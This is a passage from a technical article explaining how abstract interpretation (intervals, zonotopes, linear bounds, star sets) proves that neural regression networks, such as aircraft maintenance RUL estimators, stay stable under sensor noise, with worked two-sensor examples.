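# Verifying the stability of deep learning regression models under sensor noise and sensor failures with abstract interpretation

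## What does it mean for a regression network to be stable under sensor noise?

A regression network is a neural network that outputs a quantity, such as a stress, a battery's charge or a number of flight cycles, rather than a category. Engineers train regression networks to estimate things that are hard to measure directly from sensor readings. These readings always contain some error, and an estimate that changes sharply when one reading shifts by one percent is a poor basis for a decision. Verifying that a trained network is stable means proving that its output stays within an agreed distance of its normal value for every sensor error in an agreed range. Testing cannot prove this, because the range contains more combinations of readings than anyone can try. Abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, can sometimes prove it by computing limits that the output cannot exceed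 for any error in the range.

Much of the published work concerns remaining useful life (RUL), the time left until a component needs repair or replacement, which no gauge shows. Kefalas, in a dissertation at Leiden University, treats RUL as an unknown random variable that engineers must estimate from monitoring data. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment supplier, developed a neural RUL estimator for mechanical bearings. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's page on its joint project with the company, describes the estimator as a tool for on-ground maintenance. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, present such an estimator as a public test problem for verification tools, and VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for those tools, uses the same problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues,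 2026) adds that the estimate could also inform pilots about a component's health during flight.

### The network and its input

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies an activation function to every component of the result. The usual activation function is ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The Collins networks also contain convolutional layers, which reuse a small set of weights at many positions of the input. These layers still compute weighted sums, so the definitions below apply to them too. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network is a function f that assigns a number f(x) to each input x.

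The input x is a sensor window, a block of readings from several sensors over several time steps. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026) preprocesses C-MAPSS, a widely used collection of simulated turbofan engine failures, in the common way. It uses 30-cycle windows, caps the target remaining useful life (RUL) at 125 cycles, and drops sensors whose readings stay constant. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson, 2023) keeps 17 channels of the same kind of data over 30 time steps, so its network estimates RUL from 510 numbers. Its other network estimates the charge of a lithium-ion battery from five signals, or 150 numbers per window.

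### Local stability

Take one window x from the test data, and let B be the set of windows that the sensors might have reported in its place. The network is *locally stable* at x, with tolerance δ, if

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every x′ in B.

B is the *input set*. The *tolerance* δ is the largest output change the requirement allows, in the output's units. The network is unstable at x if even one window in B changes the output by more than δ, however unlikely that window is.

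Names and symbols vary between papers. Many use the term "local robustness", and *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) notes that the draft aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983 calls the same property "stability". But EASA lists stability and robustness separately. Pal and colleagues write δ for the size of the input noise and ε for the output tolerance, so their formula looks like the one above with the letters swapped.

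This property is local, whereas a global property would have to hold for every pair of nearby windows in the input space. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) calls the global property global robustness and treats it as a relational problem, one that compares several runs of the network whose inputs all vary. In the local case, x is fixed, so a single run gives f(x) in advance and only x′ varies. Industrial studies have mostly checked the local property at multiple points. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replace global requirements on a RUL network with a representative set of local ones at points of the test data. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, check 1,000 test points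 for Airbus surrogate models, which are networks that replace a slow engineering simulation and predict the stresses in an aircraft part from the loads on it.

A network with two sensors is small enough to work through by hand:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Both sensors nominally read 1, and each may be off by 0.2 in either direction, so x₁ and x₂ range independently over [0.8, 1.2]. At the nominal reading y = ReLU(2) − ReLU(0) = 2. Over the input set the sum x₁ + x₂ never falls below 1.6, so the left-hand ReLU always passes it on. The difference x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.4 to 0.4, so the right-hand ReLU may or may not be active:

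- If x₁ ≤ x₂, it outputs zero and y = x₁ + x₂.
- If x₁ > x₂, it outputs x₁ − x₂ and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂.

Neither formula can give less than 1.6 or more than 2.4. The readings (0.8, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.2) give these bounds, so the true output range is [1.6, 2.4]. The output can move by at most 0.4 from its nominal value, so the network is locally stable at (1, 1) for any tolerance of 0.4 or more.

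### Control theory, training and accuracy

Local stability of a RUL estimator concerns a single evaluation of f on slightly changed inputs, with no feedback or trajectory. Kirov and colleagues warn in a footnote that this usage differs from that of control theory, where stability describes whether a system running over time settles back after a small push or runs away. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark of the control-theory type, in which a neural controller flies a simulated quadrotor. The proof relies on a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that should decrease as the system moves, and the tools must verify this condition on randomly chosen rings of states.

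In machine learning, stability can also describe the learning algorithm, which is stable if a small change in the training data, such as replacing a few engines, leads to a similar trained network. EASA has objectives for the stability of both the learning algorithm and the trained model. The formula above concerns only the trained model, because f is fixed.

The confusion with accuracy is the most tempting. A network that returns 60 cycles whatever it reads is perfectly stable and quite useless. If r is the true value, then

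|f(x′) − r| ≤ |f(x′) − f(x)| + |f(x) − r|,

so the error under noise is at most the stability tolerance plus the error that the network already makes at x. A stability proof limits only the part that noise adds.

Published experiments sometimes mix stability with accuracy. Pal and colleagues define robustness by the distance from f(x), as above, but in their experiments they place the permitted band around the actual battery charge or RUL. With their band of ±10 for RUL, a network that already overestimates by 8 can go only 2 higher before it fails, and one that is off by 12 fails without any noise. A network may therefore fail this test because it is inaccurate.

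Verification can also bound the error itself, at least for small problems. In a talk hosted by MathWorks, Collins Aerospace describes dividing a low-dimensional input space into regions and verifying that the network's error stays below a threshold in each one. This requires knowing the correct output throughout each region, which is possible when the network approximates a known mathematical function but not when the data come from a worn bearing. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, instead compute a statistical measure that suggests, with high probability, an upper bound on the network's mean squared error on a data set when noise of a given size perturbs the inputs. Their method needs little computation and treats the network as a black box, but it gives no bound for the worst window, which determines local stability.

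### How large a change is too large?

For a classifier, a change in the output matters when it changes the class. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the standard form of the verification problem, which is to check whether every input in a small neighbourhood of a fixed input has the same class label. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, list a benchmark of small controllers with noisy sensors. These controllers choose from a discrete set of commands, so the question is whether noise can change the command.

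A regression output has no such boundary. Unless the network is constant around x, some reading in the input set changes its output. Someone who knows how the output will be used has to decide whether a shift of three cycles is harmless, because the mathematics doesn't determine that.

Whether a regression network counts as stable can depend on how much output deviation is tolerated. Pal and Johnson (2022), in *Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool*, study a network that reconstructs a 100-sample signal disturbed by a voltage spike and passes the result to a controller. They point out that the acceptable deviation depends on the device that receives the signal. The computed output bounds stay within a tolerance of ±0.0389 at all 100 samples, but within ±0.0233 at only 95.

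The simplest choice is an absolute tolerance, such as ±10 cycles of RUL. This is 8% of the usual range, which is capped at 125 cycles, but a change of ten cycles matters more to a mechanic when the estimate is 12 than when it is 100. A relative tolerance, such as ±5% of f(x), scales with the output, so it shrinks to zero as the output does. For RUL, this happens at the end of life, when the estimate matters most.

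Ducoffe and colleagues combine the two forms. The output may move in either direction by 1 if |f(x)| is at most 10, and by 5% of |f(x)| if it is larger. They call this rule the "bow tie", after the shape of the permitted region, and took the numbers from safety requirements set by Airbus's structure experts. Oddly, the tolerance drops from 1 to about 0.5 just above 10 and does not return to 1 until |f(x)| reaches 20. Their networks have 81 outputs, each with its own permitted range, and a test point counts as stable only if all 81 stay within their ranges.

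The tolerance need not be symmetric either. A RUL estimate that is too low leads to an early replacement and costs money; one that is too high can leave a failing part in service. The natural requirement then has separate limits for the two directions:

−δ₋ ≤ f(x′) − f(x) ≤ δ₊

with δ₊ smaller than δ₋. A maintenance team might accept an estimate that noise lowers by 20 cycles but not one that noise raises by more than 5. Verification becomes no harder, because a tool has to check an upper and a lower limit in any case. If only overestimates are dangerous, the lower limit can go.

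The Collins benchmark also contains two other kinds of requirement that resemble stability. Monotonicity requires the estimate to move in the expected direction when an input shifts towards more wear; Ladner and colleagues report shifts of 5% to 20%. "If-then" properties require the output to lie in a stated range whenever the inputs lie in stated ranges, without reference to f(x). The tools handle both in much the same way as stability, but proving one of these properties does not prove the others.

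### From sensor error to a box

The usual input set is a *box*, which gives each reading its own interval, independent of the others. If sensor i has a maximum error of eᵢ, the interval for its reading xᵢₜ at time t is [xᵢₜ − eᵢ, xᵢₜ + eᵢ]. Data sheets often give the error as a percentage p of the reading instead, and the interval becomes [xᵢₜ − p|xᵢₜ|, xᵢₜ + p|xᵢₜ|]. Ducoffe and colleagues use this form with p = 0.05 for all 216 inputs of their networks.

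The recorded window x also contains noise. If each reading is within an absolute error eᵢ of the true value, the true value is also within eᵢ of the reading, so the true window lies inside the box around x. Stability at x therefore also limits how far f(x) can be from the output that perfect sensors would have produced.

Stability also depends on which readings the noise can change. Pal and colleagues distinguish four patterns, in which noise affects either one sensor channel (which they call a "feature") or all of them, at either one time step or every time step in the window.

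| Pattern | Readings that vary | Count in a window of 17 channels × 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single feature, single instance (SFSI) | one channel at one time step | 1 |
| Single feature, all instances (SFAI) | one channel at every time step | 30 |
| Multifeature, single instance (MFSI) | every channel at one time step | 17 |
| Multifeature, all instances (MFAI) | every channel at every time step | 510 |

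If the interval widths are the same, the MFAI box contains all the others. A proof for MFAI then covers every pattern, and a counterexample for SFSI refutes stability in every larger box that includes the same reading. Larger boxes take more computation, and Pal and colleagues left MFAI out for the turbofan network partly for this reason. They also argued that noise on all features over an extended period is unlikely in an industrial setting. That may be true of electrical interference, but ordinary measurement error affects every reading of every sensor all the time, and MFAI is the only one of the four patterns that fits it. The robustness properties of the Collins benchmark fall between SFSI and MFAI, with 2 to 16 inputs perturbed by 5% to 40%.

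The box must go through the same preprocessing as the data before it reaches the network, and this step is easy to get wrong. Most RUL networks take z-scores as input, which are computed by subtracting a channel's mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose a temperature channel has a mean of 600 degrees and a standard deviation of 5. A sensor error of ±1 degree becomes ±0.2 at the network's input. An error of 1% of a 600-degree reading is ±6 degrees, which becomes ±1.2, more than one standard deviation of the channel's training data. Channels that hardly vary have small standard deviations, so even a slight sensor error can become a wide interval after scaling.

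A percentage taken after scaling gives a different box. A temperature of 600 becomes 0, so 5% noise allows no variation. A temperature of 610 becomes 2, and 5% of that is 0.1, or half a degree. Ducoffe and colleagues apply their 5% to normalised loads, so a load with a normalised value of zero does not vary in their boxes. Pal and colleagues state their noise as a percentage of the mean. They convert the turbofan channels to z-scores, which have a mean of zero over the training data, so rebuilding the box requires knowing which mean they used. A careful specification gives the error in physical units and then converts it. The tolerance needs the same conversion if the network's output is scaled.

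Another difficulty is that random noise often has no hard limit. Suppose each of 510 readings has independent Gaussian noise, and an engineer makes each interval three standard deviations wide on either side. A single reading stays inside its interval 99.7% of the time, but all 510 stay inside together only about a quarter of the time (0.9973⁵¹⁰ ≈ 0.25), so most real windows fall outside the box. Using five standard deviations raises the chance that all 510 stay inside to above 99.9%, but it makes the box much larger and the property harder to satisfy.

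Boxes also cannot represent relationships between errors. Two sensors on the same power supply may err together, but a box contains every combination of their errors, including many that the hardware cannot produce. Proofs remain valid, since a property that holds for the whole box also holds for the real errors inside it, but the tool may report a violation that could never occur. In the two-sensor network, suppose a common cause always pushes the sensors in opposite directions by equal amounts, so that x₁ = 1 + t and x₂ = 1 − t with |t| ≤ 0.2. Then y ranges only from 1.6 to 2, and noise never raises the estimate, but the box also contains (1.2, 1.2), where y = 2.4.

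Some tools accept more precise input sets than boxes, such as the star sets described in *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026). A star set contains all points of the form c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ whose coefficients α satisfy a system of linear inequalities. With centre c = (1, 1), one direction v₁ = (1, −1) and |α₁| ≤ 0.2, a star set describes the opposed errors exactly. The engineer has to know how the errors are correlated, because a wrong assumption would exclude readings that do occur. A box is the more cautious choice when nobody has measured the correlation.

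Drift is more serious because it can move readings outside the input box. If a sensor's offset keeps growing over months, it eventually exceeds the error listed on the data sheet for a new device, and a proof for intervals based on that error no longer applies. A missing or stuck reading may be wrong by the sensor's entire range, so it needs a different kind of input set.

### The negated property and the three verdicts

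Verification tools work with the opposite of the requirement. Under the rules of VNN-COMP, as Ladner and colleagues set them out, the specification file describes a counterexample, and the property holds if no input fits the description. For local stability the description reads:

some x′ in B has f(x′) > f(x) + δ or f(x′) < f(x) − δ.

The "or" comes from the absolute value and lets a tool check the two directions separately. With 81 outputs, there are 162 ways to break the requirement. Ducoffe and colleagues assign each one a yes-or-no variable and require the solver to set at least one variable to yes.

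Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, writes the same question as a maximisation. Let u and l be the upper and lower limits on the output. For a single output, define g(x′) as the larger of f(x′) − u and l − f(x′), which is positive exactly when x′ breaks a limit. The network is stable if the maximum of g over the box is at most zero. This version also shows how much room is left. For the two-sensor network and three different tolerances, the correct answers are:

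| Tolerance δ | A counterexample would need | Maximum of g | Does stability hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | y > 2.6 or y < 1.4 | −0.2 | yes |
| 0.5 | y > 2.5 or y < 1.5 | −0.1 | yes |
| 0.3 | y > 2.3 or y < 1.7 | +0.1 | no: (1.2, 1.2) gives y = 2.4 |

A verification tool may return one of three verdicts. *Proved* means that no counterexample exists in the box. This verdict can be trusted only if the method is sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved. *Violated* comes with a specific window x′, which anyone can check by running the network on it. *Unknown* means that the tool ran out of time or that its bounds were too wide. Suppose a tool establishes only that y is at least 1.4 in the two-sensor network. This bound is correct but does not rule out y = 1.45, so the tool cannot prove stability for δ = 0.5 even though the network is stable for that δ.

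VNN-COMP penalizes incorrect results but not inconclusive ones. A correct "proved" or "violated" earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns nothing, and an incorrect result incurs a 150-point penalty.

Random sampling can't prove that a network is stable. Ducoffe and colleagues report that Airbus used to assess stability by drawing random points around each test input. This can find a violation, but if it finds none, the verdict is "unknown", however long the search ran. Sampling can't cover every possible input, since a box over 216 inputs has about 10⁶⁵ corners alone.

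Pal and colleagues assign each time step a robustness value of 1 if the computed output bounds lie within the permitted range and 0 otherwise, and they describe a 0 as "non-robust". But their bounds are an over-approximation, which means they contain every reachable output and possibly some that no input produces. A 0 may therefore mark either a real violation or a stable window whose bounds came out too wide, and a single percentage calculated from these values doesn't distinguish between the two.

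## How does abstract interpretation bound a network's output?

Abstract interpretation calculates with a whole box of sensor windows at once. It starts with a shape described by a few numbers, such as one interval for each reading, and computes a new shape after every layer. Each new shape must contain every value the layer can produce from points in the previous one. The last shape gives a lower and an upper limit on the network's output.

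Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, developed this idea for computer programs, to unify kinds of program analysis that had seemed unrelated. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, explain it as a series of simplifications. An exact description of a program would list all its possible runs. A simpler description gives only the values that each variable can have at each line and leaves out the order in which they occur. A still simpler one replaces each set of values with an interval. These simplifications add possibilities but never remove any, so an error that is absent from the simplified description cannot occur in the program. The analysis can raise a false alarm, however, because an interval may include a value that would cause an error but that no run produces. Avionics developers already use the analyser Astrée, which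 applies this method to check C programs of a few million lines for run-time errors, with very few false alarms.

A trained network is also a program, and in one respect it is easy to analyze. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that it typically has no loops, but it has far more nonlinear steps than ordinary software. Shapes that work well for ordinary programs therefore often work poorly for networks. For example, octagons, which limit the sums and differences of pairs of variables, take more computation than intervals but are no more precise on the weighted sums of a network layer.

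### The soundness condition

An abstract domain is a family of shapes. For a shape S, let γ(S) be the set of all points inside it. Let g be one layer of the network and G the rule that computes a new shape G(S) from S. The literature calls G an abstract transformer. The rule is sound if

g(v) lies in γ(G(S)) for every shape S and every point v in γ(S).

This condition concerns a single layer, but it carries over to the whole network. Suppose the network f applies the layers g₁, g₂, …, gₖ in order. Choose a first shape S₀ that contains the box B, and compute S₁ = G₁(S₀), S₂ = G₂(S₁) and so on. Now take any window x′ in B:

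- x′ lies in γ(S₀), so the soundness of G₁ puts g₁(x′) in γ(S₁).
- g₁(x′) lies in γ(S₁), so the soundness of G₂ puts g₂(g₁(x′)) in γ(S₂).
- After k such steps, f(x′) lies in γ(Sₖ).

Since x′ could be any window in the box, γ(Sₖ) contains every output the network can produce from the box. This holds no matter how much the earlier shapes overestimate. A developer can therefore prove each rule sound once, on paper, and use it in any network with that kind of layer.

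If all of γ(Sₖ) lies between f(x) − δ and f(x) + δ, the analysis has proved stability. Otherwise the result is "unknown", because the part of γ(Sₖ) outside that range may contain no output the network can actually produce.

When two sound analyses give different limits for the same neuron, the true values lie within both, so a tool can keep the higher lower limit and the lower upper limit. Choosing the tightest possible shape at every step does not guarantee the tightest shape at the end.

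### AI2 and the first large networks

Pulina and Tacchella applied interval analysis to neural networks in 2010. In 2018, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues presented AI2, which they describe as the first scalable analyser for the common layer types, including convolutional layers. AI2 works with any domain that supports a few basic operations. It handles a ReLU by splitting the current shape into a part where the ReLU's input is negative and a part where it is not. It sets that input to zero in the negative part, leaves the other part unchanged, and then encloses both parts in one new shape.

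Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on image classifiers, where it proved useful robustness properties for convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons. It proved substantially more properties with zonotopes than with intervals. On networks with at least 1,200 neurons, it took a few minutes, while Reluplex, an exact solver, took hours. Enclosing the two parts in one shape again took a lot of computation, so later analysers replaced this step with direct formulas for each domain.

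### Intervals

The simplest domain stores a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each neuron. The lower limit of a weighted sum uses the lower limit of every input with a positive weight and the upper limit of every input with a negative weight. The upper limit uses the opposite choices. A ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)], because it never decreases as its input grows.

In the two-sensor network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), both readings lie in [0.8, 1.2]. Write z₁ and z₂ for the inputs of the two ReLUs and a₁ and a₂ for their outputs. The intervals are:

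- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ lies in [1.6, 2.4], and so does a₁.
- z₂ = x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.4, 0.4], so a₂ lies in [0, 0.4].
- y = a₁ − a₂ lies in [1.6 − 0.4, 2.4 − 0] = [1.2, 2.4].

The true range is [1.6, 2.4], so the upper limit is exact and the lower limit is 0.4 too low. An output of 1.2 would require a₁ = 1.6 and a₂ = 0.4 at the same time, which is impossible because a₁ = 1.6 only when both sensors read 0.8, and a₂ = 0.4 only when x₁ = 1.2 and x₂ = 0.8. Each interval in the list is the tightest possible for its neuron, but separate intervals do not record that a₁ and a₂ depend on the same two sensors.

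For δ = 0.6, the output must stay at or above 1.4. Interval analysis cannot prove that it does, so it returns "unknown". It can prove stability only for tolerances of 0.8 or more, which is twice the actual change in the output.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of shared causes. It writes each neuron as a centre plus multiples of *noise symbols*, unknown numbers between −1 and 1 that different neurons can have in common. The two readings become

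x₁ = 1 + 0.2e₁ and x₂ = 1 + 0.2e₂.

Weighted sums of such expressions are again expressions of the same kind, so affine layers cause no loss at all:

z₁ = 2 + 0.2e₁ + 0.2e₂ and z₂ = 0.2e₁ − 0.2e₂.

A neuron's range extends from its centre in both directions by the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. This gives [1.6, 2.4] for z₁ and [−0.4, 0.4] for z₂, as before.

How a ReLU acts depends on the range [l, u] of its input z. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes the expression through unchanged. If u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is active for some inputs in the box and inactive for others. Such a neuron is *undecided*; many papers call it "unstable", which is unrelated to the stability of the output. The graph of an undecided ReLU has a kink, so a zonotope cannot represent it exactly.

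Later in 2018, Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, gave a direct formula for this case and built the analyser DeepZ on it. They enclose the graph between two parallel lines of slope λ, with λ between 0 and 1. The lower line is λz, which touches the kink at z = 0. The upper line must clear both ends of the graph, the points (l, 0) and (u, u). To clear the right end it has to lie at least u(1 − λ) above the lower line, and to clear the left end at least −λl. The first requirement shrinks as λ grows and the second increases, so the gap between the lines is smallest when they are equal:

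u(1 − λ) = −λl, which gives λ = u/(u − l) and a gap of −ul/(u − l).

The region between the lines also has its smallest area at this slope. The new expression follows the line midway between the two, and a fresh noise symbol covers half the gap on either side:

a = λz + μ + μe_new, with μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

For z₂, l = −0.4 and u = 0.4, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1. The rest is arithmetic:

a₂ = 0.5(0.2e₁ − 0.2e₂) + 0.1 + 0.1e₃ = 0.1 + 0.1e₁ − 0.1e₂ + 0.1e₃

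y = a₁ − a₂ = (2 + 0.2e₁ + 0.2e₂) − a₂ = 1.9 + 0.1e₁ + 0.3e₂ − 0.1e₃

The coefficients add up to 0.5, so y lies in [1.4, 2.4], which proves stability for δ = 0.6. The improvement over intervals comes from e₁, which contributes 0.2 to a₁ and 0.1 to a₂. Interval analysis treats the two neurons separately, so it would add these contributions to get 0.3, while tracking e₁ across both neurons lets the analysis subtract them and get 0.1.

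For a₂ alone, the zonotope gives a looser bound than the interval. Its expression for a₂ ranges over [−0.2, 0.4], although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Both bounds are sound, so a tool can keep the interval [0, 0.4] alongside the expression.

Noise symbols can also describe errors with a common cause. If two sensors have equal and opposite errors, a single symbol describes both, which gives x₁ = 1 + 0.2e₁ and x₂ = 1 − 0.2e₁. Then z₁ is exactly 2, z₂ = 0.4e₁, and the same rule gives y = 1.9 − 0.2e₁ − 0.1e₃, or [1.6, 2.2]. This proves stability for δ = 0.4, whereas interval analysis uses a separate interval for each sensor and again gives [1.2, 2.4].

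On a small digit classifier with 610 hidden neurons, DeepZ was faster and more precise than AI2. It was as precise as Fast-Lin, an early analyser that uses linear bounds, and up to 2.5 times faster.

### Linear bounds

Zonotopes carry information forwards from the input, whereas the third domain, DeepPoly, stores inequalities between neighbouring layers and substitutes them backwards to compute a bound. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly. Zhang and colleagues had published a closely related method, CROWN, in 2018, and the 2025 monograph by Singh and colleagues treats the two as one domain. Each neuron has a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of earlier neurons, plus a numeric interval [l, u].

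For a weighted sum, both functions are the sum itself, so nothing is lost. For an undecided ReLU, the analysis needs a straight line above the graph of max(0, z) between l and u. The graph starts at (l, 0) and ends at (u, u), and the line through these points is

h(z) = u(z − l)/(u − l).

The line h(z) = u(z − l)/(u − l) never falls below the ReLU graph between l and u. For z ≤ 0, the ReLU returns 0, and h(z) is at least 0 because z ≥ l. For z ≥ 0, the ReLU returns z, so we need z ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Multiplying by u − l and cancelling uz gives −zl ≤ −ul, which is equivalent to z ≤ u because −l is positive. No lower line would work, because every valid upper line must be at least 0 at z = l and at least u at z = u, which are the values h takes there.

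The lines 0 and z both bound the graph from below. Together with h, they form a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph. DeepPoly keeps only one of the two lower lines, because with both, every substitution would have to try each combination, and a sum over p undecided neurons with positive weights would have 2ᵖ lower bounds. It chooses the line that leaves the smaller area below h. This area is u(u − l)/2 for the line 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for the line z, so DeepPoly uses 0 when u ≤ −l and z otherwise. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 would also be sound, and some tools adjust the slope to tighten the final bound.

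For the undecided neuron of the example, these rules give 0 ≤ a₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 0.2. To bound y = a₁ − a₂ from below, replace each neuron with a positive coefficient by its lower line and each neuron with a negative coefficient by its upper line. Then continue to the input:

y ≥ z₁ − (0.5z₂ + 0.2)
 = (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.2
 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.2

Both coefficients are positive, so the line is smallest over the box at (0.8, 0.8), where it equals 0.4 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.4. For the upper limit, the signs reverse and a₂ is at least 0, so y ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.4. The certified range is again [1.4, 2.4].

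The analysis needs to substitute all the way back to the input. If it stops at z₁ − 0.5z₂ − 0.2 and inserts the intervals for z₁ and z₂, it gets 1.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.2, which is no better than interval analysis. The last substitution tightens the bound because it combines the terms in x₁, which partly cancel.

| Method | Certified range of y | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [1.2, 2.4] | proved | unknown | unknown |
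| Zonotopes | [1.4, 2.4] | proved | proved | unknown |
| Linear bounds | [1.4, 2.4] | proved | proved | unknown |
| True range | [1.6, 2.4] | stable | stable | stable |

The proofs for δ = 0.6 have no margin because the permitted range also starts at 1.4. A tool that rounds its limits outwards to allow for floating-point error could compute a lower limit just below 1.4 and return "unknown".

The lower line also indicates that the second sensor matters more, since its coefficient is 1.5 for x₂ and 0.5 for x₁. The line stays valid over any smaller box inside the original one, so if a better second sensor halves the error in x₂, then x₂ is at least 0.9 and the certified lower limit rises to 0.4 + 1.35 − 0.2 = 1.55, enough to prove δ = 0.5. Halving the first sensor's error instead raises the limit only to 1.45.

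Zonotopes and linear bounds agree in this example, but neither is better in every case. For the output ReLU(z₂), the zonotope gives [−0.2, 0.4] and linear bounds give the exact range [0, 0.4]. For the output ReLU(z₂) − 0.5z₂, which equals |z₂|/2, the zonotope gives the exact range [0, 0.2] because the z₂ terms cancel and leave 0.1 + 0.1e₃. DeepPoly gives [−0.2, 0.2] because its lower line for ReLU(z₂) is 0, which leaves −0.5z₂ as the lower bound on the output. According to the 2025 monograph, the DeepPoly/CROWN domain often gives more precise results in practice.

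Its worked example is a small classifier with two inputs, each uncertain by 0.3, and the property to prove is that one output always exceeds the other. Intervals fail to prove this. Zonotopes give a lower bound of 0.11 on the difference between the outputs, and linear bounds raise it to 0.2. Both methods have to bound the difference directly because the separate ranges of the two outputs overlap. Local stability of a regression network is simpler to check because f(x) is a fixed number, so a range for the single output f(x′) is enough.

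### Why the bounds are loose

Interval bounds ignore the dependence between neurons, which can make them useless even in a network without a ReLU. Suppose one layer computes s = x₁ + x₂ and d = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes (s + d)/2 and (s − d)/2. Together, the two layers return x₁ and x₂ unchanged. But if both inputs lie in [0.8, 1.2], interval analysis gives [0.6, 1.4] for each output, which is twice as wide, because it treats s and d as independent. Ten such pairs of layers multiply the width by 1,024, from 0.4 to about 410. Zonotopes and linear bounds return the exact interval at any depth, because they lose no precision on affine layers.

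The linear bounds' own loss of precision comes from undecided neurons, where the upper line lies above the true graph. The gap is largest at the kink, where it equals −ul/(u − l). In the example this is 0.16/0.8 = 0.2, exactly the difference between the certified limit of 1.4 and the true minimum of 1.6. At (0.8, 0.8) the true value of a₂ is 0, but the upper line allows 0.2.

Star sets, which Pal and colleagues used for their battery and turbofan networks, keep the whole triangle and find the output limits by linear programming. They also give 1.4 here, because the point with a₂ = 0.2 lies on the edge of the triangle. Since the triangle is the smallest convex region around the graph of one ReLU, no convex enclosure that treats this neuron separately can give a higher limit. Raising it requires handling several operations jointly or splitting the problem into cases.

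If each sensor in the example may be off by up to ε instead of 0.2, with ε below 1, the true output falls by at most 2ε. Zonotopes and linear bounds certify a fall of at most 3ε, and intervals certify at most 4ε. Both overestimates grow in proportion to ε because the same neuron is undecided at every such noise level.

In larger networks, more noise also makes more neurons undecided. For example, a neuron whose nominal input is 0.5 and can move by 2ε in either direction stays active up to ε = 0.25 and adds no error. The gap is about 0.09 at ε = 0.3 and about 0.5 at ε = 0.6, so doubling the noise makes it more than five times as large.

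The effect compounds with depth because each gap widens the ranges in the next layer, and wider ranges leave more neurons undecided, with larger gaps. Precision also depends on training, which affects how many neurons are undecided around a typical input, so an analysis may prove a property for a large network and fail on a smaller one.

The DeepZ experiments show the decline on a convolutional digit classifier with 34,688 hidden neurons, trained with a procedure designed to make proofs easier. Singh and colleagues proved robustness for 97% of the test images at pixel noise of 0.1, 79% at 0.2, and 37% at 0.3. The drop overstates the loss of precision, because some of the unproved images probably have real counterexamples, which also become more common as the noise grows. The average running time rose from 5 to 17 seconds over the same range. DeepZ adds one noise symbol for every undecided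 neuron, and each symbol makes the later layers slower to analyze.

### What the analyses cost

If each layer of a network has n neurons, a normal run takes about n² multiplications per layer, and interval analysis takes a small multiple of that. Zonotopes store one coefficient per noise symbol for each neuron, so with p symbols a layer takes about n²p multiplications. p starts as the number of readings that vary, which is at most 510 for the turbofan window.

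Computing linear bounds takes about n²L operations per neuron, because each substitution may pass through every earlier layer. The analysis needs an interval for every hidden neuron to determine which ReLUs are undecided, so bounding all nL neurons takes on the order of n³L² operations.

| Domain | What it stores for each neuron | Approximate work for the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | two numbers | n²L |
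| Zonotopes | one coefficient per noise symbol | n²pL |
| Linear bounds | two linear functions and two numbers | n³L² |
| Star sets | an expression whose symbols obey linear constraints | up to two linear programs per neuron |

For five layers of 100 neurons, these formulas give 50,000 multiplications for intervals and 25 million for linear bounds. A laptop can do either in well under a second. The difference matters more for networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons, or when a tool repeats the analysis on thousands of smaller boxes. General polyhedra, which allow any set of linear constraints between neurons, are even more precise, but the best ReLU rule for them takes exponential time.

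To save computation, many tools run interval analysis first and use a slower domain only for properties that intervals cannot prove. DeepPoly can also save computation by stopping its substitutions after a few layers or substituting fully for only some of the neurons, but this loosens the limits. The rules for each neuron do not depend on the others in its layer, so a graphics processor can apply them to a whole layer in parallel.

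### Convolutions, smooth activations and recurrent layers

Convolutional layers compute weighted sums, so all three domains handle them with the rules for affine layers. Most of the coefficients are zero, and an efficient analyser exploits this. Many convolutional networks also contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each group. If one value's lower limit exceeds the upper limits of all the others, DeepPoly passes that value through exactly. Otherwise, it bounds the output from below by the value with the highest lower limit, and from above by a constant equal to the largest upper limit in the group.

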